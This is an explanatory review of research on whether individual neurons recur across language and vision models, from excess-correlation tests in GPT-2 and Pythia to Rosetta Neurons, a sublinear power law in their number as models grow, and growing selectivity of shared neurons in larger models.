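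Each neuron then has a best match in each of the other four models, but even a fairly high correlation between them may not be meaningful. The best of 98,304 candidates will correlate fairly well by chance. Two networks might also represent the same information in a layer but divide it among their neurons in arbitrary ways, and some neurons would still correlate moderately.

To deal with both problems, the team made a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. As in *Network Dissection*, the resulting units are random mixtures of the layer's neurons and together span the same space. If only the space mattered, a neuron in model a would match some mixture in model b about as well as it matches a real neuron.

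The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the gap between the two kinds of match, averaged over the set $M$ of other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j\in N(m)}\rho^{a,m}_{i,j} - \max_{j\in N_R(m)}\bar\rho^{a,m}_{i,j}\Big)$$

$N(m)$ is the set of neurons in model $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron in that set. $N_R(m)$ is the set of random mixtures, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with one of those mixtures. Gurnee's team called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

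Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.80, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.83, which average 0.79. If its best matches among the mixtures average 0.22, its excess correlation is 0.57 and it counts as universal. With the same four matches but a baseline of 0.35, its excess correlation would be 0.44 and it would not count as universal, because almost any set of axes would reproduce more of its agreement with the other models.

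A baseline of 0.22 suggests that neuron $i$ shares something with many units at once, such as a general response to position in the text. As a rough comparison, if the 4,096 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 medium were uncorrelated and equally variable, and one of them was a perfect copy of neuron $i$, that copy would typically have a correlation of about 1/64 with a random mixture of the layer's neurons. Even the best of 98,304 mixtures would reach only about 0.07.

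Unlike mutual nearest-neighbour matching, this test sets a minimum strength, so a pair with a correlation of 0.31 could never pass. It also doesn't require matches to be mutual, so several near-identical neurons in model a can all pass by matching the same neuron in model b. Because the test averages over four models, a neuron could also pass with strong matches in three of them and none in the fourth. This seems rare in practice, since the gap between a universal neuron's best and worst match across the four models averaged only 0.105.

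### How many neurons passed

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) passed the threshold of 0.5, compared with 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M. The threshold is a convention, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and a lower one would admit more neurons.

They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, which would explain the drop from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its share is less than a third as large. The two models differ in their training data and in how they encode position. GPT-2 also used dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, while Pythia didn't. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with similar weights than either of the other models, and these near-duplicates raise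 its count of universal neurons.

Matched neurons tended to lie at similar depths in the two models, as one would expect when both have the same architecture. Matches between generators and vision transformers did not show this tendency.

### How universal neurons differ from the rest

The team found that universal neurons usually had larger weights than other neurons in the same layer. Training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so large weights should survive only if they improve predictions enough to offset the penalty. This is indirect and fairly weak evidence that the neurons matter, because most of the neurons with the very largest weights in GPT-2 medium simply responded to the token that marks the start of a text.

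Universal neurons also had a large negative input bias, the constant the layer adds before applying its nonlinear function. A neuron with such a bias stays off unless the input strongly matches its weights, so it is active on fewer tokens.

The shape of the distribution of a neuron's values gives a more direct sign of selectivity. Skew is positive if the distribution has a long tail of high values. Excess kurtosis measures how far rare extreme values dominate:

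$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Raising deviations to the fourth power gives extreme values most of the weight, and subtracting 3 makes the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian zero. A neuron whose value is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on all the others has an excess kurtosis of about 95 and a skew of about 9.8. If it were 1 on half of all tokens, its excess kurtosis would be −2 and its skew 0.

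Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics on the values before the nonlinear function, because GELU flattens negative values and would skew even a Gaussian distribution. (They report kurtosis without subtracting 3.) Universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, meaning they were usually negative and occasionally very positive. Most other neurons had skew and excess kurtosis near 0, like a Gaussian.

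A monosemantic neuron for a rare feature should look like the universal neurons. But high kurtosis doesn't prove that a neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that fires on two unrelated rare words would also score highly. Pearson correlation has a similar limitation. When kurtosis is high, a few strong activations determine most of the correlation, so two neurons can match closely because they share their main feature and still differ in what else they respond to. Even at a correlation of 0.8, 36 per cent of the variance isn't shared.

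### Families of universal neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the team wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit or is a plural noun, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

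Here $\mathbf{v}$ holds the neuron's activations, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled yes. If a neuron's variance is 1 overall, 0.2 on the tokens labelled no and 5 on the one per cent labelled yes, the label explains about 75 per cent of the variance.

Neurons in the largest family each respond to one particular word or part of a word, and most are in the first two layers. This is a little surprising, because the model already has a separate input vector for each token. Some of these neurons distinguish between a string of letters as a whole word and the same string inside a longer word, so they may add detail that the input vector lacks. Each neuron in one subgroup responds to a single letter, and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 English letters.

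The comma neuron mentioned earlier belongs to a family of neurons that respond to the previous token and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons, concentrated in layers 0 to 2, respond to how far into the text a token is, and hardly at all to the token itself. Other neurons, spread through the network, respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.

Context neurons respond to the kind of text or its topic. One is active in medical writing such as research abstracts, and three others respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Many are always active on non-English text, so they resemble the neurons for single languages such as French but are less specific. Topics are harder to label automatically than letters or commas, so the tests probably missed many context neurons.

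Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the start-of-text token, so there are fewer distinct concepts than universal neurons. Weight decay may explain the duplication, because two neurons with half the weight each incur a smaller penalty than one with the full weight. The duplicates may also respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones. The team found very few neurons with identical weights, which fits the second explanation better than the first. It also fits a third, in which the neurons estimate the same feature with independent errors that partly cancel out.

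All these descriptions rest on what activates the neurons. To learn what the neurons do, the team turned to their output weights.

### Predicting and suppressing tokens

A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which converts the final vector at each position into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W_U$ by a neuron's output weights gives the neuron's approximate direct effect on each of GPT-2's 50,257 logits. For a prediction neuron, most of these effects are close to zero, but a few related tokens get a large increase. One such neuron raises the logits of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron instead lowers the logits of a few related tokens, such as those containing an opening bracket. Both kinds have high kurtosis, calculated here over the vocabulary rather than over a text, but prediction neurons have positive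 skew and suppression neurons have negative skew. A third kind splits the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering those of tokens that don't.

Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these kinds. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them at the end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters show a similar pattern. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to 11 models and found that the number of prediction neurons peaks about 85 per cent of the way through the layers.

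Counterintuitively, neurons that suppress year tokens are more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could. Their evidence comes from weights and activations, and they didn't test this role with an intervention. The weights show what a neuron adds directly to the logits, but later layers can amplify or cancel that effect. The best interventional support comes from an experiment in which Shilov's team removed six "an" neurons from Llama-3.1-8B.

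### Changing the entropy of the output

Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing, which was puzzling because weight decay penalizes large weights.

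Layer normalisation explains this. Just before the unembedding, it subtracts the mean of the final vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If a neuron adds a large component in a direction that $W_U$ ignores, the standard deviation rises, and dividing by it shrinks the rest of the vector. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the model is less confident, and the entropy of its output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) nearly doubles.

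Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron at a series of values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As the value rose, the divisor and the entropy grew sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. They cautioned that forcing a neuron to a chosen value shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text, and that in some cases a higher value lowered the entropy.

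*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later filled this gap. It replaced each neuron's activation with its average over ordinary text, a much milder change, and measured the effect on the model's loss (its prediction error) both normally and with the divisor held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it, so these neurons do work through the normalisation.

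Stolfo and colleagues also found that about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's final vector have almost no influence on the logits, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. Entropy neurons also exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. This kind of universality differs from a high excess correlation, because the team identified the neurons by their weights and effects without checking whether they respond to the same tokens in different models.

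The entropy neurons act as a hedge by lowering the model's confidence, which raises its loss on correct predictions and reduces it on wrong ones. They are active, for instance, when a passage repeats and the model might be too sure that the repetition will continue.

### Switching attention heads off

An attention layer has several heads, each of which assigns weights that set how much it draws on earlier tokens. These weights always sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put nearly all their weight on the start-of-text token. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector this token contributes is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head that puts 90 per cent of its weight there passes on a little more than a tenth of its usual output.

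The team looked for neurons that switch an attention head off by making it attend to the start-of-text token. They compared each neuron's output weights with the direction that produces this attention in a given head, and chose the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. Then they removed the neuron's contribution from the input of that head alone. The head's attention to the start-of-text token fell and its output grew where the neuron had been active. The team also found five more neuron-head pairs, including some in which the neuron switches the head on.

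Because the deletion affects only one connection, this is clean evidence that the neuron controls the head. It doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on that control.

### When universal neurons appear in training

Researchers have since tracked universal neurons through training, using five checkpoints from each of five GPT-2 small models and correlations over 5 million tokens. Universal neurons tended to remain universal at later checkpoints, particularly in the early and the deeper layers. Ablating them significantly affected the models' predictions, measured by cross-entropy loss. Some of this effect could be due to their large weights, so the most informative comparison would be with other neurons with equally large weights. The set of shared neurons seems to stabilize fairly early in Pythia too, where Dravid and colleagues found that the number of Rosetta Neurons shared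 by two seeds settles after about 25,000 of 143,000 training steps.

### What 1 to 5 per cent means for the universality hypothesis

These results are strong evidence against universality, if that means that networks trained on the same data develop the same neurons. Even under the most favourable conditions, at least 95 per cent of neurons failed the test for recurrence. The share that recurs depends on the test, but mutual nearest-neighbour matching between two seeds of Pythia-160M still pairs only 8.6 per cent of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does.

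But Olah's team had proposed that features are universal, and features can recur even when individual neurons don't. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how much superposition lowers the correlations. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature, and its counterpart mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. With a baseline of 0.22, a neuron needs an average match above 0.72 to count as universal, so it would fail if its counterparts each mixed in one other feature. If both neurons mix two features equally but share only one, the correlation drops to 0.5.

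To test this, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their seed. Each network had to store up to 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair arranged their shared features so differently that almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks meant to recover the underlying features from the activations. Matching these recovered features instead of neurons gave much higher agreement for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lower agreement for those with 8, perhaps because the two small networks had stored different features.

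Comparing whole layers instead of single neurons has the same problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that standard measures of similarity between layers also depend on how each network packs its features. If two networks store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons each, using independent random mixtures, their similarity is about 0.09, where identical layers score 1. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than this if they compress their features less.

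So a low share of universal neurons is compatible with largely universal features, but isn't evidence for them. The toy networks had known features to recover, but nobody has a list of GPT-2's features. Liu and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders agree better across real vision and language models than raw activations do, as expected if superposition hides some of the agreement.

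Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that under idealised conditions, including exactly as many neurons as underlying variables and no negative activations, the best solution gives each variable its own neuron. Two networks that reached this solution would match neuron for neuron. Real networks don't meet these conditions, but some of their neurons may come close to representing a single variable, and the theory suggests that these should match. In GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, neurons that scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability tended to have better matches in the other models, although the link was weaker than in vision models.

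Some of the mismatch between neurons may reflect real differences in what the models learned, because models that differ only in their seed don't always end up making the same predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked how far apart such models' predictions were during training. The predictions first converged sharply and then moved apart. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did, and Gurnee's team could compare only small models.

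## How the number of shared neurons grows with model size

Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but two sizes are too few to show a trend, and they left the effect of size as an open question. Comparing larger and more varied models was difficult because different model families split text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up, and because the number of correlations to compute grows with the square of the number of neurons. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues dealt with both problems and counted Rosetta Neurons in language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion. Larger models shared more neurons with each other, but these neurons made up a smaller fraction of the total.

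### Comparing models with different tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and each model family tends to have its own. One might split "rethinking cats" into "re", "think", "ing" and " cats", while another produces "reth", "inking" and " cats". A neuron in the first model then has four activations for this text and a neuron in the second has three, and only " cats" covers the same letters in both.

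Dravid's team solved this by comparing token boundaries in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Every token covers a run of bytes, whichever tokenizer produced it, so the team could keep only the boundaries that fall at the same byte in both tokenizations. In the example, these are the start of the text, the point before " cats" and the end, which leaves two shared spans, "rethinking" and " cats". The team then averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens in each span. If a neuron in the first model has activations of 0, 6 and 0 on "re", "think" and "ing", its value for "rethinking" is 2. Every neuron in both models then has one value per span, so the Pearson correlation can be computed as before.

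Averaging blurs the response of a neuron that responds to one token inside a longer span, so the method probably misses some matches when two tokenizers often split text differently. This should affect the number of matches more than how fast that number grows with model size, because models in the same family generally use the same tokenizer at every size.

Matching neurons between large models still takes a lot of computation. Two models with 2 million neurons each have 4 trillion possible pairs. The team's program computes the correlations in blocks and keeps only the best candidates for each neuron, but matching two models of about 30 billion parameters took around 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

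### Matching with one-step diffusion models

For images, the team again paired a generator with a recognition model, but replaced the GANs of *Rosetta Neurons* with transformer-based diffusion models. The 2023 method failed on multi-step diffusion models, in which each neuron has a different activation map at every step. The newer generators use only one step, so each neuron has one map per image, as in a GAN.

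The team generated 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and fed them to recognition models from three families: OpenCLIP (open versions of CLIP), DINOv2 (a successor to DINO that also learns without labels) and Pixio (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images).

The mixed images remove a weakness of the 2023 dictionaries, many of which covered a single kind of object. Two neurons that respond alike only on pictures of tench are much less likely to match when few of the images show tench.

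### One partner per neuron

*Rosetta Neurons* used $K=5$ so that near-duplicates in one model wouldn't crowd each other out. This suits a search for concepts but complicates counting, because one neuron can belong to as many as five pairs. With $K=1$, each neuron has at most one partner, so the number of pairs equals the number of shared neurons in each model. But a group of near-duplicates may then yield only one match, so the count is closer to the number of distinct shared features than to the number of neurons that respond to them.

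### The power law

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. All were base models, without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team paired models of similar size from two families, such as Pythia-12B and OPT-13B, ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile through both and counted the matches. Repeating this at several sizes gave a curve for each pair of families, to which they fitted

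$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $|R|$ is the number of Rosetta Neurons, $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. An exponent $\alpha$ of 1 would mean that a constant share of neurons recurs at every size. The fitted exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7, in both language and vision.

The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has $50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$ times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of the total falls almost fivefold. The share would fall sevenfold with an exponent of 0.5 and about threefold with 0.7. The number of parameters grows by a factor of about 300 over the same range, so the exponent relative to parameters is roughly 0.4.

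The number of shared neurons also followed a sublinear power law under a stricter definition. When two curves had a model in common, the team counted only that model's neurons that had a partner in both of the other families.

The fitted power laws, which appear as straight lines on logarithmic axes, explained about 99 per cent of the variance. This close fit is not decisive evidence for a power law, because each model family comes in only a handful of sizes, which gives each curve few points, and many smooth rising curves look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. The evidence that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the network is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

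The amount of text could also affect the exponent. For one pair of models with about 7 billion parameters each, the team found that the set of matches became steadily more stable as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. They chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and compute. But if larger models have more neurons for rare features, a fixed sample may contain too few examples to match some of them, which would make the counts for the largest models a little low. Repeating the measurements for the whole curve with 100 million tokens would show whether this happens.

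### Ruling out chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that greater width or depth can inflate standard similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared features. They re-examined the hypothesis that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality, using shuffled data to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance. After this correction, much of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but the networks were still similar in which inputs they represented as close neighbours.

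Mutual matching could have had a similar problem. Suppose the correlations between two networks with $N$ neurons each were independent random numbers. A pair is a mutual best match if its correlation is the highest of the $2N-1$ entries in its row and column, which would happen with probability $1/(2N-1)$. The $N^2$ pairs would then produce about $N/2$ matches on average, a number that grows in proportion to $N$ even though the networks have nothing in common.

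Dravid and colleagues checked for chance matches by applying the procedure to untrained networks with random weights and by repeating the scrambled-input control at each model size. Untrained networks had few matches, and scrambling left the 20 to 100 mentioned earlier. Neither count showed a consistent trend with size. These numbers are far below $N/2$, presumably because neurons within a network are far from independent, and a few with rare, very strong activations are the best match in most of the chance comparisons. With correctly aligned inputs, Pythia-160M and the smallest GPT-2 have 2,672 matches, so chance can explain only a few per cent of them.

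The exponent depends little on $K$. The team repeated one language curve and one vision curve with larger values of $K$, and the exponents stayed within a narrow sublinear range. This makes it less likely that the share falls merely because larger networks contain more near-duplicate neurons that compete for the same partner.

### Varying only the size

Model families differ in data, architecture and length of training, and a larger model may share more neurons simply because it has trained on more text. The Pythia models avoid this problem because every size trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers can therefore also compare two models that differ only in their seed.

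After training on the same number of tokens, two seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia shared 517 of 3,072 neurons (16.8 per cent), while two seeds of the 410-million-parameter version shared 5,178 of 98,304 (5.3 per cent). The larger model has 32 times as many neurons but only ten times as many matches, and the fitted exponent was 0.68. This comparison is the best evidence that size itself lowers the share, although it covers much smaller models than the main curves.

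At 160 million parameters, two seeds of Pythia share 8.6 per cent of their neurons, while Pythia and GPT-2 share 7.2 per cent. Changing the training data, the tokenizer and details of the architecture evidently reduces the number of matches only slightly. Most of the neurons that are not shared between families are also not shared between two seeds of the same model.

These shares are higher than the 1.26 per cent of neurons in Pythia-160M that passed the excess-correlation test, mainly because mutual matching sets no minimum correlation. A neuron whose best match has a correlation of 0.5 can count as a Rosetta Neuron if no other neuron competes for that match, but it would usually need an average correlation above about 0.7 across several models to count as universal. Duplicate neurons probably narrow the gap, because a group of them can add several universal neurons but perhaps only one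 mutual match.

### Competition for a limited number of neurons

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues turned their picture of features competing for neurons into a mathematical model. Rank the features by how much they help the network predict, with $r=1$ the most useful, and suppose that their importance falls as a power of rank:

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta=2$, for instance, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

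The next quantity is how cleanly a single neuron represents a feature. For the neuron that represents feature $r$ best, the isolation score is

$$s_r = \frac{\text{variance due to feature } r}{\text{variance due to other features} + \text{noise}}$$

If feature $r$ contributes a variance of 6, other features 1.5 and noise 0.5, then $s_r = 3$. A score of 0 means the feature has no neuron of its own, though the network may still represent it in a pattern spread over many neurons.

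This score determines how well the neuron matches its counterpart in another network. If both networks isolate the feature equally well and mix in other features independently, the correlation between the two neurons is $s_r/(1+s_r)$, or 0.75 when $s_r=3$. Dravid and colleagues therefore count a feature as having a Rosetta Neuron if its score is at least a threshold $\tau$. They require $\tau > 1$ so that the feature contributes more to its neuron than everything else combined, and no neuron can count for two features.

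Isolating a feature has diminishing returns. Treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature, the team showed that it reduces uncertainty about the feature by an amount proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$. Raising the score from 0 to 1 is worth 0.69 on this scale, but raising it from 9 to 10 is worth only 0.10. Isolation also has a budget. If the total variance of the neurons is at most proportional to their number $N$ and the noise never falls below a fixed level, then the scores can add up to at most $\kappa N$ for some constant $\kappa$. The best allocation is the one with the highest total benefit,

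$$U = \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r)$$

among those that stay within this budget and give no feature a negative score.

At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, since otherwise moving some of it from one feature to another would increase the total. The value of a little more is $w_r/(1+s_r)$. Setting this equal to a constant, and writing $r_0$ for the rank at which the score reaches zero, gives

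$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r \le r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{for } r > r_0$$

The budget determines the cutoff $r_0$. Replacing the sum over features with an integral from 1 to $r_0$ gives

$$\kappa N = \frac{r_0^{\beta}}{\beta-1} - \frac{\beta r_0}{\beta-1} + 1$$

Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, the first term dominates when $r_0$ is large, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. A feature passes the threshold $\tau$ if its rank is at most $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$. The number of Rosetta Neurons is therefore also proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$, a sublinear power law.

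The numbers are simple when $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, because the budget equation becomes $N = (r_0-1)^2$. With 10,000 neurons the cutoff is at rank 101, and with a million it is at rank 1,001. The isolation scores at several ranks are:

| Rank of feature | Score with 10,000 neurons | Score with 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 400 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 156 |
| 200 | 0 | 24 |
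| 800 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, the smaller network has 50 Rosetta Neurons, and the larger network, which has a hundred times as many neurons, has 500. The number of Rosetta Neurons grows more slowly than the network because most of the additional budget goes to features that were already inside the cutoff. Feature 10, for example, already had its own neuron, and its score rises a hundredfold.

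### How far to trust the explanation

The team didn't measure $\beta$ independently. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 implies a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2, but any exponent below 1 corresponds to some $\beta$ above 1, so the fit can't confirm the explanation. Testing it would require estimating the importance of features by another method and predicting the exponent before counting neurons.

The team simulated the model using artificial networks with up to 131,072 neurons and values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. Mutual matching recovered exponents close to $1/\beta$, but the team had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial activations. The simulation therefore shows that the matching method would detect such an allocation, but gives no evidence that training produces one.

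The derivation also makes the ordinary simplifying assumptions that features are uncorrelated, that both networks rank them the same way, and that features always outnumber neurons and grow in number at least as fast. The form of the budget matters more, because it limits the total variance of all the neurons but not the variance of any single neuron. With $\beta=2$, the most important feature takes about 60 per cent of the budget in a large network, and the variance of its neuron has to grow in proportion to the size of the network.

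This assumption seems unrealistic, and the result depends on it. Suppose instead that no neuron's variance could exceed a fixed limit. The isolation scores would then have a ceiling, and any budget left over from the leading features would go to lower-ranked ones. Provided the ceiling was above the threshold, the cutoff and the number of Rosetta Neurons would both grow in proportion to $N$, and the share of Rosetta Neurons would no longer fall.

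These two versions differ in how the selectivity of Rosetta Neurons changes as networks grow. In the original model, their average selectivity rises, whereas with a ceiling it would stay about the same. Dravid and colleagues find that it rises, which favours the original version.

In the model, a stricter threshold reduces the number of matches but leaves the exponent unchanged, which agrees with the experiments on $K$. The excess-correlation test is roughly a stricter threshold, so the number of universal neurons should also rise with size. In GPT-2, however, it fell from about 1,530 in the small version to 1,253 in the medium one, which has 2.7 times as many neurons. The many near-duplicates in GPT-2 small may explain the drop, and two models are too few to refute a trend. Applying Gurnee and colleagues' test to the Pythia seeds at all five sizes would be an easy way to check whether the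 law depends on the definition of a shared neuron.

### The exception of DINOv3

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, doesn't follow the law. Dravid and colleagues matched DINOv3 models with diffusion models and found that the number of Rosetta Neurons didn't rise consistently with model size, although the same procedure showed a clear trend for DINOv2. They suggest this is because DINOv3's training adds a constraint that pushes certain statistics of the network's representations to stay close to what they were earlier in training.

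*DINOv3* (2025) describes this constraint, called Gram anchoring. During long training runs, the largest model kept improving at classifying whole images but became worse at tasks that depend on individual patches, such as marking the outline of an object. Patches that had little to do with each other had begun to look similar to the network. To prevent this, the developers compared the current model with an earlier version of itself. They collected the normalised output features of all the patches in an image into a matrix, $X_S$ for the current model and $X_G$ for the earlier one, and added the loss

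$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of $XX^{\top}$ measures how similar two patches are, so the loss penalises changes in these similarities but leaves the features free to change in other ways. For instance, rotating all the features together does not change the loss. Gram anchoring is therefore a somewhat surprising explanation, since the loss does not directly depend on whether a feature lies along a single neuron or is spread over several. It could still have an indirect effect, because keeping the similarities fixed may change which features the network needs.

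A bigger difficulty is that the developers applied Gram anchoring only to the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. They trained the smaller ones, which have 21 million to 800 million parameters, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. They left Gram anchoring out of this step because they saw no problem with patch similarities in the smaller models. If Gram anchoring disrupted the neurons in those models, it must have done so through the large model they learned from. Distillation alone can't be the explanation either, because the smaller DINOv2 models were also distilled from a larger one, and DINOv2 follows the law.

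Several other things changed between the two versions, including the size of the teacher, the training images and how the network encodes position. A more direct test would count the 7-billion-parameter model's matches with one generator immediately before and after Gram anchoring, which began only after a million training steps. If the count barely changed, something other than Gram anchoring would have to be the cause.

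The law holds for vision models with quite different training objectives, including matching images to captions and filling in hidden patches, so it isn't specific to one method. But DINOv3 departs from the law even though it shares much of its training method with DINOv2. Until researchers know why, they can't assume that a new family of models will follow the law without first counting its shared neurons at several sizes.

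## Whether shared neurons are more selective and more important than others

The power law describes only how many neurons recur. In the second half of their 2026 paper, Dravid and colleagues tested whether those neurons are also easier to understand and whether the network depends on them. Their main result, which they call the Neuron Polarization Effect, is that as models grow, Rosetta Neurons become more selective, while the remaining neurons stay unselective or become less selective. Their model of features competing for neurons predicts this effect.

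Nobody can count the features a real neuron represents, so the team used three proxies, one for language models, one for vision models and one that works for both.

### Selectivity in language models

For language models, the team measured how narrowly a neuron's output weights target particular tokens. They computed the cosine similarity between those weights and each token's unembedding vector, then took the excess kurtosis of these values.

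Suppose the cosines for 50,000 tokens follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is roughly what random directions give in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Their excess kurtosis is zero, but it rises to about 13.5 if ten of the tokens instead have a cosine of 0.5. Cosines don't depend on the length of the weight vector, so large weights alone don't raise a neuron's score.

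In Pythia, the average for Rosetta Neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

The average selectivity of the remaining neurons fell as that of the Rosetta Neurons rose, which suggests that the two groups really do diverge in selectivity. Stricter selection alone could explain the rise, because Rosetta Neurons make up a shrinking share of the network, and the top 2 per cent of any group will have a higher average than the top 7 per cent. But stricter selection should also raise the average of the remaining neurons, because more of the fairly selective ones would be left among them.

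The measure is more informative about the Rosetta Neurons than about the rest. A neuron with a score near zero doesn't directly promote or suppress a few particular tokens, but it may still have a single meaning. The comma neuron in GPT-2, for example, could score near zero if it only passes information to later layers. A high score doesn't guarantee a single meaning either, because the ten tokens in the example could be five forms of one word and five forms of an unrelated word.

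Depth could also affect the averages, since neurons near the output tend to act more directly on the vocabulary, and the team didn't match the two groups by layer for this comparison. However, the distribution of Rosetta Neurons across layers follows no consistent pattern as models grow. In Pythia-6.9B they are concentrated in the early layers, which should, if anything, lower their score.

The kurtosis of a neuron's values before the nonlinear function, which Gurnee and colleagues had used on GPT-2, is the proxy that works for both kinds of model. It also showed polarization, but it is less independent of the matching than the vocabulary measure. Pearson correlation gives rare, strong activations a lot of weight, so a search for highly correlated pairs may favour neurons that have them. The vocabulary measure is better evidence because it is based on output weights, which play no part in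 the matching.

Because the team studied only base models, it's unknown whether the pattern survives their further training into assistants.

### GPT-5.4 as a judge of vision neurons

Vision models have no vocabulary to compare output weights with, so the team used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge these models' neurons. For each neuron, they ranked 50,000 generated images by its average activation across all patches. They then gave GPT-5.4 the top 20 images, with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all of them.

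At each model size, the team tested five samples of 100 Rosetta Neurons and five of 100 other neurons. In OpenCLIP, the share that GPT-5.4 classified as monosemantic rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the others. The pattern was the same in DINOv2 and the diffusion models.

To check the judge, GPT-5.4, the team tested whether it could predict which images activate a neuron, using 500 random neurons from one of the smaller OpenCLIP models. For each neuron, GPT-5.4 saw the top 20 images and then ten new ones without activation maps. Five of the new images were the neuron's next-strongest, and five came from the bottom half of the ranking. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On average, it correctly picked 3.5 of the five activating images and wrongly picked about 0.5 of the other five.

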